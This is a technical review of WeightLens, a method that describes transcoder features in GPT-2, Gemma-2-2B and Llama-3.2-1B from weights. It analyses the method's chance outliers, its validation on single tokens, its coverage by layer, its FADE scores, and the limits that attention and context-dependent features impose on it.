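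These instructions include an example in which the activating tokens are "on" and "pada" (an Indonesian word for "on"), the promoted token is "behalf", and the suppressed tokens are "on" and "in". The sample answer is that the feature represents "on" in the context of "on behalf of". This description is more informative than "on" alone, but it can mislead. The word "behalf" comes after "on", so the feature helps to predict it and can't be activated by it.

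### How many outliers would appear by chance

WeightLens applies its cutoffs to very long lists, so even strict cutoffs can let some scores through by chance. The following estimate does not come from Golimblevskaia and colleagues. If the encoder vector had no real relationship to any token or earlier feature, and the scores followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 1,350 in every million scores would still have a z-score above 3, about 32 would exceed 4, and about 3.4 would exceed 4.5.

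| List of scores | Length | Cutoff | Expected outliers by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tokens | 50,257 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B tokens | about 256,000 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B tokens | about 128,000 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B features in one earlier layer | 16,384 | 3 | 22 |

The higher token cutoff makes sense for the models with larger vocabularies, because with a cutoff of 4, Gemma would have about eight chance outliers per feature instead of one.

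The connections to earlier features are a bigger source of noise. A layer-20 feature in Gemma connects to features in 20 earlier layers, so about 440 of those connections would be outliers by chance. Many of the earlier features have no validated description to pass on, but the rest could still add hundreds of irrelevant tokens.

Real scores don't follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. Tokens with longer embedding vectors tend to get more extreme scores from any encoder vector, related or not, and using a single mean and standard deviation for the whole vocabulary doesn't correct for this. The true numbers of spurious outliers could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table. Still, being an outlier isn't enough to show that a token belongs in the description.

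Without validation, the errors would also multiply from layer to layer, because each feature would inherit the mistakes of the features before it. Let $a$ be the expected number of chance tokens from the vocabulary and $k$ the expected number of chance connections to each earlier layer. If every description passed on all its tokens, a feature in layer $n$ would collect

$$T_n = a + k\,(T_0 + T_1 + \dots + T_{n-1}) = a\,(1+k)^n$$

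spurious tokens, counting repeats. With Gemma's values of $a \approx 0.87$ and $k \approx 22$, the total is about 20 in layer 1, 465 in layer 2 and 10,700 in layer 3. In layer 4 it reaches about 248,000, which is nearly the size of the vocabulary. Real features would fare somewhat better because their connections are not all random. But inheritance is clearly unusable unless something removes bad tokens at every layer.

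Irrelevant candidate tokens are unlikely to pass validation. On a typical token, about 70 of the 16,384 features in Gemma's layer 7 are active, and about 13 in layer 21. If irrelevant candidates had only an average chance of activating a feature, about four in 1,000 would pass in layer 7 and about one in 1,000 in layer 21. The actual pass rate is probably higher, because WeightLens selects candidates for their large weights, and some of those weights do help activate the feature.

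### A late feature for the word "all"

Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B (L20F8684) shows why WeightLens needs both sources of candidates. The feature responds to the word "all", but its embedding projection gives tokens such as "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". These are the second halves of names (Phnom Penh, de Gaulle and Kaiser Permanente) and have no apparent connection to "all".

L20F8684 inherits the correct token, "all", from the description of an earlier feature, L18F8684, which has an outlier connection to it. The embedding projection alone would have produced no correct candidate for L20F8684, and validation could not have added one, because it only removes candidates such as "Penh".

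Both features are numbered 8684. This may be a coincidence, since the order of features in a transcoder is normally arbitrary. The two transcoders could also have started training from the same random values, in which case part of the connection between the features might be left over from that starting point.

An attribution graph traced on a real sentence containing "all" measures how much L18F8684 contributes on that sentence, whereas WeightLens uses only the virtual weight between the two features. Earlier features that are inactive on the sentence contribute nothing, so most of the chance connections disappear from the trace.

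A traced circuit can also reveal contributions that WeightLens cannot include, such as attention to an earlier word that strengthens or weakens the response to "all". The description "all" is nearly complete if L18F8684 accounts for most of the later feature's activation in many different sentences, but it names only one of the conditions if other features or attention heads account for most of that activation. The outlier weight can't distinguish these cases because it is equally large in both.

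### What validation keeps and what it discards

Validation works well for L21F199, a Gemma feature for insects that live on plants, because the feature needs little context. The name of an insect usually refers to the same thing whatever comes before it.

L3F9607, which responds to code that uses the Python charting library matplotlib, is less suited to WeightLens. The procedure keeps "receptor" in the description because the feature fires on that token alone, but discards "plots", which is obviously related to the feature's main function, because the feature doesn't fire on it alone.

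The likely reason is that "plots" can refer to charts, land or conspiracies, and the feature may respond to the word only when the surrounding code makes its meaning clear. The second assumption can account for this only by treating "plots" as a token that does not fit the feature's concept, although it does fit in the right context.

The success of "receptor" is a separate problem. The feature does fire on it, so the description is accurate but incomplete. Someone who read only the description would expect a feature about biology and would not guess that it responds to plotting code. The rule would also count a weak response to "receptor" the same as a strong one, although weak activations are often the least representative of what a feature does.

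WeightLens has a similar difficulty with words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces. It can test only one token at a time, so a feature that detects a whole word at its final piece may not fire on that piece alone. For example, "Penh" could be the right token for a feature about Phnom Penh and still fail the test if the feature fires only when "Phnom" comes before it.

### Firing alone and firing in every context

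Validation checks only whether a token activates the feature when it appears alone, but the second assumption requires the token to activate the feature in every context. Suppose a token adds 3 to a feature's pre-activation and the bias is −2. The feature activates at strength 1 when the token is alone. If attention to an earlier word adds −1.5 in some sentence, the total falls to −0.5 and the feature does not activate. A token that adds only 1 fails validation, but it would activate the feature in a sentence where attention adds 2.

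There is also evidence that features can respond to isolated tokens without responding to anything in a large sample of text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated supposedly dead features in Gemma, most of the successful prompts were just a start token and one other token. Neuronpedia's sample of text may not have contained the right words, or some of these features may fire on those words only at the very beginning of a text.

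The first token of a text is unusual because it can attend only to itself. Each head's attention scores over the available positions add up to 1, so the first token's score for itself is 1 in every head. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the attention block therefore applies the same fixed linear transformation to the first token of every prompt. Later tokens usually combine information from several positions.

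In nearly all the models tested in that study, this transformation leads to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at the first position. They appear in the intermediate layers whatever the first token is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studies the related tendency of attention heads to focus on the first position. Removing GPT-2's position vector for that position largely eliminated this tendency, while removing the start token's signal left it essentially unchanged.

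This could lead WeightLens to accept wrong tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs for layer 8 of GPT2-small always learned a feature for the first position. The feature took large values, typically between 14.6 and 14.8, only at that position. A transcoder feature like this would fire on every token that the model processed alone, so every candidate would pass. WeightLens would then describe a position detector using whichever tokens were outliers in its weights.

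Massive activations, a few huge values in the residual stream, could also lead WeightLens to reject correct tokens, because they shrink everything else when the model normalises the stream. Suppose the part of the stream that depends on the token has a length of 10, and a massive activation adds a coordinate of 100 at right angles to it. The total length is then about 100, so the token's signal is ten times smaller after normalisation than it would otherwise be, and it may no longer outweigh the feature's bias.

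A start token placed before the candidate might help by occupying the first position. Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't say whether they used one, but their published code should show whether they did. Anyone who repeats the procedure needs to know, because the same candidate could pass in one setup and fail in the other.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that massive activations persisted when the input began with a start token. Their locations did not change in two Llama 2 models, but some moved onto the start token in Mixtral-8x7B.

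The validation test on isolated tokens may represent full stops and newlines better than it represents most words. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that these tokens attend heavily to themselves in many heads even when other tokens come before them, so they behave in a sentence much as they would alone.

Two controls that need little compute would make the step more convincing. The first is to run each feature on random single tokens as well as on the candidates. If a feature fires on most of the random tokens, it is probably responding to the position, and a pass means little. The second is to place each candidate after random strings of tokens, which requires no corpus. If the feature fired on the candidate after all 20 random strings, one could be 95% confident that it would fire after at least 86% of such strings. This would only partly test the "regardless of context" claim,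 because random strings are not natural sentences.

### In what sense WeightLens uses only weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues say WeightLens interprets features using only the weights of the model and its transcoders. This is true of the search for candidate tokens in the vocabulary. The validation step runs the model on single tokens, so the whole procedure is weight-only in a loose sense that allows such runs.

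The validation runs also affect which candidates later features receive. After layer 0, many candidates come from the descriptions of earlier features, which contain only tokens that have already passed validation. Without validation, WeightLens would produce very different lists of candidates, whereas Liu and Deng's interpretations would stay the same without their runs of the model.

WeightLens needs no corpus, and it needs an explainer model only in the version that uses GPT-4o mini to write a summary. Lemmatisation brings in some outside knowledge of language, but its rules are fixed and anyone can inspect them.

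Since validation uses single tokens, a simple alternative to using virtual weights is to run the model once on every token in the vocabulary and record which features fire. Each run gives the activation of every feature in every layer, so Gemma would need about 256,000 single-token runs. That is less than 3% of the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used for activation-based descriptions. Under the same setup, the results would include every token that WeightLens could validate, and some that it misses because they are not outliers in the weights.

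Comparing WeightLens with this exhaustive list would show how much the weights contribute. The weights aren't needed to find tokens that activate a feature in isolation, so they would have to help by selecting among those tokens, keeping only the ones with a strong connection that explains why the feature fires. For a feature that detects the first position, the exhaustive list would contain the entire vocabulary, making it obvious that the feature doesn't depend on particular tokens, while WeightLens would return a few tokens that looked like a normal description. But for a feature that fires weakly on many unrelated tokens, the weights could pick out the few that matter.

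## How many features WeightLens covers and how good its descriptions are

WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features got no description because no candidate token passed validation.

A feature counts as covered even if its description is badly incomplete. For example, the Gemma feature for matplotlib code counts because "receptor" passed validation. The percentages therefore measure how often WeightLens finds at least one activating token, not the share of features that are context-independent. In the blind rating of Pythia-410M features, which used a stricter criterion, only 12% were rated context-free.

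### Coverage by layer

Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that many early features in these models respond reliably to particular tokens. In Gemma and Llama, coverage drops sharply in the middle layers and partly recovers later, but GPT-2 has no such drop.

WeightLens's coverage of Gemma is lowest at layer 12, where few features have a validated token and most respond to very specific patterns in the context. By layer 21, token-based features are common again. Many of them link a word to the one that usually follows it, as in "apologize for" or "will be".

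Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that layer 12 has low coverage despite being very sparse, with only about 6 features active on a typical token. But an irrelevant candidate is less likely to pass validation by chance in a sparser layer, so differences in sparsity between the transcoders may explain some of the drop in coverage. Repeating the analysis with equally sparse transcoders in every layer would show how much.

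Sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ordinary MLP neurons in layer 12 are also hard to describe. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) described MLP neurons in four layers of Gemma-2-2B from text that activates them, and the descriptions were worst in layer 12. Puri, Jain and colleagues inspected 50 neurons from that layer by hand and found them highly polysemantic. Liu and Deng also found fewer SAE features with coherent token lists in Gemma's middle layers.

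### Is rotary position encoding responsible?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the drop in Gemma and Llama probably comes from rotary position encoding (RoPE), which GPT-2 doesn't use. With rotary encoding, each attention head rotates its query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. If $R_t$ is the rotation at position $t$, the match between a query at $t$ and a key at an earlier position $s$ is

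$$(R_t\,q_t) \cdot (R_s\,k_s) = q_t \cdot (R_{s-t}\,k_s),$$

so it depends on the distance between the two tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that this introduces additional nonlinearities.

They did not test this explanation, and it is hard to see how rotary encoding could interfere with WeightLens directly. The search for candidate tokens doesn't use attention scores in any of the models. In the validation step, a token on its own has an attention score of 1 for itself, with or without rotary encoding. (If a start token comes first, rotary encoding can affect the scores, but only over a distance of one.)

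Rotary encoding could still affect coverage indirectly by changing what the model learns. For example, if it makes relative distance easier to use, the model might develop more features that depend on nearby words. The low coverage would then reflect a real difference in the features.

The models also differ in many other ways, including size, vocabulary and training data. Different groups trained the transcoders, and WeightLens uses a lower outlier cutoff for tokens in GPT-2. Features that detect the first position could also inflate GPT-2's coverage, since they would fire on every candidate. Tied embeddings, which Liu and Deng used to explain differences between Gemma and a larger Llama model, can't explain this case because all three models have them.

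A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model that differ only in position encoding, then train transcoders on both in the same way. A first check that needs less compute would be to run WeightLens on a Pythia model, since Pythia also uses rotary encoding and comes in sizes close to GPT-2 Small.

### The four FADE metrics

Golimblevskaia and colleagues judged the quality of the descriptions with FADE (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation), a set of four metrics from Puri and colleagues. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

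Clarity measures whether someone could use the description to write text that activates the feature. A language model reads the description and writes varied examples of the concept. The metric then compares the feature's activations on these examples with its activations on ordinary text:

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

Here $a_c$ is the feature's activation on a written example, $a_n$ is its activation on an ordinary text, and $P$ is the share of all such pairs in which the written example activates the feature more strongly. Clarity is 0.8 when $P$ is 90% and 0 when $P$ is 50%.

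Ties need special treatment because sparse features are inactive on most text. The formula as printed would give a perfect score to a feature that never fired, since $P$ would be 0. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this, and the published software presumably does something similar.

Responsiveness uses the same formula but draws both groups from real text. For each feature, Puri and colleagues took 500 sentences, 50 from those with the strongest activations and 450 from lower levels. A judge model rated each sentence 0 if the described concept was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. They discarded the sentences rated 1 and compared the activations of those rated 0 and 2.

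Purity measures whether strong activations are limited to the described concept. It uses the same rated sentences, ranked from the strongest activation to the weakest, and calculates their average precision:

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each point $j$ in the ranking, the precision $p_j$ is the share of sentences ranked so far that contain the concept, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all concept sentences found so far. Unrelated sentences near the top of the ranking lower the score.

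Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the model's output. Puri and colleagues had the model continue 50 pieces of text by 30 tokens each, with the feature set to various positive and negative strengths, and the judge rated whether the continuations expressed the concept. If $R_m$ is the share that did at strength $m$, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max\big(\max_m R_m - R_0,\; 0\big)}{1 - R_0}.$$

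They ran this resource-intensive test only on features that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. The metric is also poorly suited to features that suppress a concept, because only increases raise the score.

Unlike WeightLens, the evaluation needs both a corpus and a judge. For the corpus, the researchers split a held-out part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, into single sentences. A feature that depends on an earlier sentence may therefore never fire during the evaluation, even if its description is good.

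The judge is also a source of error. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and compared its ratings with those of GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93% of the sentences that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, and only 45% of those it rated as partial matches.

Comparisons between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute scores. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim switched the language model in their own pipeline for describing weights, the share they counted as interpretable changed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the transformers they studied stayed the same.

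### Scores on Gemma features

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored descriptions of about 250 Gemma features in each of ten layers. They compared three versions of WeightLens with two sets of activation-based descriptions. One set came from Neuronpedia, whose exact procedure is not well documented. The other came from MaxAct\*, a method from the FADE paper that shows an explainer model 15 texts sampled from the 1,000 that activate the feature most strongly.

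MaxAct\* is a reasonably demanding baseline because its designers used FADE to improve its prompts. Puri, Jain and Golimblevskaia led the work on FADE and also worked on WeightLens. Other researchers have adopted FADE's metrics too, including in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language.

The table shows the average scores over the ten layers, with each layer weighted equally. These averages do not appear in the original paper.

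| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens, activating tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with output tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with output tokens, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The basic version of WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity than both baselines in all ten layers, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in responsiveness were much smaller, and their direction varied between layers.

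WeightLens had its lowest coverage in layer 12, but its worst descriptions were in layer 10, with clarity of 0.42 and purity of 0.29. Clarity was highest in layer 18, at 0.80.

These figures come from the detailed results in the paper's appendix, which conflict with a shorter table in the main text. For WeightLens in layers 0, 7 and 12, the main text lists a responsiveness of 0.13 to 0.24 and a purity of 0.02 to 0.03, while the appendix lists a responsiveness of 0.72 to 0.76 and a purity of 0.44 to 0.55. The baseline figures have the same discrepancy, but the layer-21 figures are almost identical in both tables.

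Both tables show the clarity advantage and the purity disadvantage, so the main comparison doesn't depend on which table is right. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also say that layers 0 and 7 have poor descriptions because so many of their features are active at once, but this claim relies on the lower figures. In the appendix, clarity in those two layers is slightly above the ten-layer average, although purity is somewhat below it.

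### Why clarity can be high when purity is low

WeightLens descriptions often name some of a feature's triggers and miss others. Suppose a feature fires equally often on "copper" and "Tuesday", but the description mentions only "copper". The language model writes sentences about copper, and nearly all of them activate the feature, so clarity is close to 1.

Now suppose that the 50 most strongly activating sentences in the sample alternate between the two words, starting with "Tuesday", and that the feature is inactive on the other 450. Every second sentence in the top 50 matches the description, so purity is 0.5. Responsiveness is still about 0.95, because the copper sentences activate the feature more than the 450 inactive ones and about half of the Tuesday ones. The trigger missing from the description therefore lowers purity much more than responsiveness.

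Golimblevskaia and colleagues give this kind of incompleteness, as in the matplotlib feature, as a reason for WeightLens's low purity.

Activation-based descriptions tend to have the opposite problem. In an example from Puri and colleagues, an SAE feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but the automatic description shortened this to "belt". Clarity is low because most sentences about belts don't activate the feature, while responsiveness and purity are high because the sentences that do activate it contain the word "belt".

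Clarity may also favour lists of words over general descriptions. A language model given the description "copper" will almost certainly use that word, whereas one given "metals used in industry" might write about steel. This advantage is fair if the feature responds only to "copper", but less fair if it responds to dozens of metals and the list contains just one.

### Output tokens, rewriting and faithfulness

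Adding output tokens reduced clarity from 0.63 to 0.56. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, by contrast, found that output tokens made activation-based descriptions better at producing activating sentences. The difference is probably because WeightLens already has a list of tokens that activate the feature, so adding output tokens mostly dilutes it. If the list for a feature that fires on "apologize" also includes "for", the language model may write sentences that contain "for" but not "apologize".

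Having GPT-4o mini turn the tokens into a sentence recovered some of the lost clarity and slightly raised purity, but the result was still less clear than the plain list of activating tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that the rewriting is optional, which supports their aim of relying less on explainer models.

Faithfulness was close to zero for every method. In most layers the average was between 0.01 and 0.07, and a score of 0.02 means about one extra continuation in 50. Since the metric also takes the best result from several strengths, scores this low are hard to distinguish from noise.

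Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to how transcoders work. An SAE on the residual stream breaks down everything the stream contains at that point, while a transcoder feature accounts for only part of what one MLP layer adds. Other features and layers may supply similar information, so changing a single feature seldom has much effect. They suggest that changing a whole circuit of related features at once may be more reasonable.

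The FADE paper's results are consistent with this. Features of an SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma had an average faithfulness of about 0.17, compared with 0.01 for the MLP neurons in the same layer. In the WeightLens evaluation, faithfulness was highest in layer 25, the last layer, where no later layers can counteract the change. WeightLens scored 0.14 there, and 0.15 with output tokens, compared with 0.09 for Neuronpedia and 0.11 for MaxAct\*.

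The averages may count features as zeros if they did not meet the required score of 0.5 on clarity and responsiveness. If so, the averages partly reflect poor descriptions of what activates the features, and near-zero averages would not show that the features have almost no effect.

### Which features the comparison includes

WeightLens has no list of activating tokens for a feature without a validated token, so the comparison must either leave such features out or score them arbitrarily. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say only that the sample has about 250 features per layer, but their other results strongly suggest that all of these features have a validated token.

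The best evidence comes from the same paper's second comparison, which evaluates CircuitLens, a companion method that traces activations on real text. This comparison uses the same two baselines, and their scores differ in six of the ten layers. The table shows the clarity of the Neuronpedia descriptions in those six layers.

| Layer | WeightLens comparison | CircuitLens comparison |
|---|---|---|
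| 0 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 21 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Neuronpedia's descriptions were the same in both comparisons, so the sets of features must have differed in those six layers. All six scores are higher in the WeightLens comparison, as one would expect if it included only features with a validated token and the other comparison included a broader sample. In the remaining four layers, the baseline scores are the same or nearly the same, and both comparisons seem to have used much the same features.

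Golimblevskaia and colleagues also split the Neuronpedia descriptions by whether WeightLens had described the same feature. The Neuronpedia descriptions scored worse for features where WeightLens had produced none, and the difference was especially visible in layer 21.

The comparison therefore supports the claim in the paper's abstract that WeightLens matches or exceeds existing methods on context-independent features, but it doesn't show that WeightLens describes a whole transcoder better than those methods do.

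WeightLens has an average clarity of 0.65 in the six layers where the samples differ. If it covered 32.7% of the features in those layers, as it does across Gemma, and every feature without a description scored 0, its average over all features would be roughly 0.21. Neuronpedia's average in the same layers is 0.37 on the broader sample.

Scoring missing descriptions as 0 may be too harsh, because a missing description is less misleading than a wrong one. Someone could also use WeightLens for the features it describes and activation-based descriptions for the rest. But activation-based descriptions also do worst on those remaining features.

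### Hard to describe or poorly learned

Golimblevskaia and colleagues summarise this pattern by saying that most interpretable features are token-based. The low scores alone can't establish this, because a description can fail even when the feature has a clear meaning. In the blind rating of Pythia's transcoder features, most of the patterns people recognised involved context. Pythia is a different model, but the result suggests that context-dependent features can make sense to a person and still be hard for an automatic method to describe.

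Alternatively, the transcoder may have learned some features badly. A feature might fire on some discussions of a topic but not on others that look just like them. Even a perfect description of its activating examples would then have low clarity, because many newly written examples would not activate it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this problem without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated an SAE feature and had it write 10 similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new passages that activate it.

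Tian and colleagues applied the test to a very wide SAE on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer where WeightLens has its lowest coverage. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were suitable, they asked people to compare some of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with real text that activated it. The raters judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83% for new passages that did activate the feature.

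Some features are therefore unreliable even though their activating examples have an obvious pattern. But only about 6% of the interpretable features in this sample had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, too few to account for most of the low scores at layer 12.

The true share could be higher among context-dependent features, because the study excluded many of the features most likely to need a long context. Tian and colleagues shortened each passage to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and they dropped any feature that often stopped firing as a result. They also excluded rare features, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled.

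Running the same test on transcoder features, with longer passages, could help distinguish between the two explanations. If features without a validated token fired reliably on new text that resembled their activating examples, the low scores would be mostly due to bad descriptions. If they often failed to fire, better descriptions would not help much, and the transcoder would need to improve.

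## Why weights alone do not explain context-dependent features

WeightLens leaves about two-thirds of Gemma's transcoder features and three-quarters of Llama's without a description. The transcoders may have learned some of these features badly, but many probably depend on earlier text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues accept that no stable list of tokens can describe such context-dependent features. A description would have to name a context, which is hard to read from weights because how much information attention carries from earlier words depends on the text.

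### How much an attention head copies

An attention head multiplies an earlier token's potential contribution to a feature by the attention score, which lies between 0 and 1.

The model computes the score in two steps. First, it compares a query vector $q_t$ from the current position with a key vector $k_s$ from each available position, which gives a raw score $m_{ts} = q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two lists of numbers. A softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

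$$\text{score}(t,s) = \frac{e^{m_{ts}}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{m_{tk}}}$$

Suppose the relevant word has a raw score of 3 and every other position has a raw score of 0. The word's share then depends on how many other positions there are:

| Other positions | Attention score of the relevant word |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

A single other position with a high score can have a similar effect. If one of the five other positions had a raw score of 5, the relevant word's share would fall from 0.80 to 0.12.

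Because of this competition, a weight in the QK circuit has no fixed effect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* derives the effect for a weight that adds $w$ to the raw score of one position. Let $A$ be that position's final attention score, $u$ what the head would contribute to a feature if it attended only to that position, and $\bar{u}$ what it actually contributes from all positions together. The weight's share of the contribution is

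$$\frac{1-r}{r}\,(u - \bar{u}), \qquad r = 1 - A\,(1 - e^{-w}).$$

Both $A$ and $\bar{u}$ depend on the rest of the text. If every position would contribute the same amount, $u = \bar{u}$ and the weight has no effect on the feature, however large it is. In the example above, a weight of 3 raises the relevant word's score from 0.17 to 0.80 when there are five other positions, but only from 0.01 to 0.17 when there are 100.

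The raw score itself depends on the features active at both positions. Liu and Deng write it as a sum over pairs of features, leaving out normalisation and the SAE's error:

$$m_{ts} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i^{(t)}\, z_j^{(s)}\, s_{ij} + \text{bias terms}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is a fixed number for each pair of features, and $z_i^{(t)}$ and $z_j^{(s)}$ are the activations of feature $i$ at the current position and feature $j$ at the other position. The same earlier word can therefore receive attention from one later word and very little from another.

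In models with rotary position encoding, such as Gemma and Llama, even $s_{ij}$ changes with the distance between the two words. Suppose the query and key are both $(1, 0)$ and the encoding rotates vectors by one radian per position. Their match is then the cosine of the distance, which is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one, −0.42 at two and −0.99 at three. Real heads combine many pairs of coordinates, most of which rotate much more slowly. Gemma 2 also alternates between layers that attend to the full text and layers that attend only to a local window, so some heads can't attend to distant words.

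Sometimes attention depends on a relation between words that no list of particular words can express. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model completes with "Sally". Attention heads called induction heads attend to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word. The OV circuit copies "Sally", but the matching happens in the QK circuit and would work just as well for "Uncle Bob".

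Their attribution graph for this prompt links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to it. They note that older methods had already explained induction in two-layer models with only attention layers, so researchers can make sense of some QK circuits. It is difficult to do this for every feature in a large model.

### Features that need several inputs together

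Even if the attention scores were known, testing one token at a time could still miss a feature that needs two inputs at once. Suppose a feature has a bias of −5, so it fires only when its inputs add up to more than 5. The current token contributes 3 directly. An earlier token contributes 4 through an attention head that attends fully to it, and less if the head divides its attention. Using the attention scores from the first table, the totals are:

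| Input | Direct | Through attention | Total | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Earlier token alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Both, with a score of 0.80 | 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Both, with a score of 0.17 | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | No |

WeightLens would reject both tokens, since neither activates the feature alone. Yet both connections are real, and the feature depends on each of them.

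With a bias of −2 instead, either token alone would activate the feature, and WeightLens could correctly list both. The weights from the two tokens are the same in both cases, so a list of strong connections doesn't show whether the feature needs both tokens or only one. In this small example, we can tell by comparing the contributions with the bias. A real feature may have hundreds of contributions, some of them negative, and many combinations could exceed the threshold.

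For example, if a feature had 20 possible inputs that each contributed 1.1, any five of them would activate it, which makes 15,504 possible combinations. A short description may still cover them all. If the 20 inputs were all words about cooking, "text about cooking" would describe every combination. But testing single words would find none of these combinations.

Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If their order doesn't matter, such a feature should respond to 200 of the 10,000 additions they tested. Listing "6" and "9" as its tokens would leave out the requirement that both be present.

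Descriptions based on examples can also fail here. The researchers first thought a feature of this kind represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it. Such sums make up 1,000 of the 10,000 additions, five times as many as the feature should respond to. They noticed the mistake because they could see the feature's activity on every problem, which is impossible for most features.

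The Gemma feature for matplotlib code, which doesn't fire on "plots" alone, may also need several inputs. "Plots" became a candidate because of a strong connection from an earlier feature, L2F13784. That connection could be part of a combination that also requires surrounding code, or it could be interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that distinguishing the two requires analyzing real inputs. A failed single-token test is therefore ambiguous for any feature that might depend on context.

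### A newline feature that depends on surrounding code

Turner and colleagues worked out what makes the newline feature in their one-layer transformer fire. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in blocks of repeated declarations, such as lists of class members in Java, TypeScript or C#.

The feature's direct weights are largest for positions and don't show this. The newline token's weight is only weakly positive, and other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights, even though the feature sometimes fires on them.

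With only one layer, there are just four kinds of input to check:

1. The current token's direct contribution.
2. The current position's direct contribution.
3. What attention copies from the positions of earlier tokens.
4. What attention copies from the earlier tokens themselves.

The two position inputs nearly cancel. When Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other in 271 stretches of text, the slope was −0.993. Their largest combined contribution was only about 30% of what the feature needs to fire.

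The feature's main input comes from earlier tokens. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to tokens that are common in code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the direct weights subtract from the total for other whitespace tokens, so the feature needs much more input from attention to fire on them than on newlines.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the feature needs a total above 5:

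| Current token | Surrounding text | Direct | Through attention | Total | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | Code declarations | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Other whitespace | Code declarations | −3 | 6 | 3 | No |
| Newline | Ordinary prose | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | No |

If attention contributed 8.5, the other whitespace token would reach 5.5 and the feature would fire weakly. The newline's direct weight matters mainly because it is not strongly negative. Someone looking for tokens with the largest positive weights would have no reason to choose the newline.

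A search like WeightLens would probably miss this feature because the newline's weight is not an outlier and a newline processed alone has no code before it to attend to.

Even in such a simple model, Turner and colleagues used data to work out which weights mattered. When they sorted the direct weights by their measured effect on the model's output, the newline and whitespace tokens ranked highest. Running the model on real text showed that the position inputs cancelled out and the code tokens supplied the signal.

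### Too many combinations to test

One response would be to test combinations of tokens instead of single tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which make about 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 127 trillion ordered triples. Turner and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens, but it can process 1,024 at a time, so there are $4{,}096^{1{,}024}$, or about $10^{3{,}699}$, possible full-length inputs.

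The weights can narrow the search, but the number of connections grows with depth because, at each attention layer, information can either stay in the residual stream at its current position or pass through one of the heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, which gives 13 options at every layer.

| Layer of the feature in GPT-2 Small | Attention layers before it | Routes from a token to the feature |
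|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 | 2 | 169 |
| 3 | 4 | 28,561 |
| 7 | 8 | about 816 million |
| 11 | 12 | about 23 trillion |

These figures leave out routes through earlier transcoder features, and they count a route only once however many positions it could connect.

On a real input, the attention scores are known and the Jacobian adds up all the routes. Without the scores, each route has its own unknown multiplier, and adding up the routes would hide the differences between contexts.

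Ameisen and colleagues considered computing the virtual weights between features through every attention head. They noted that these weights would not be useful without an account of where each head attends, and would still omit connections that pass through several heads in succession.

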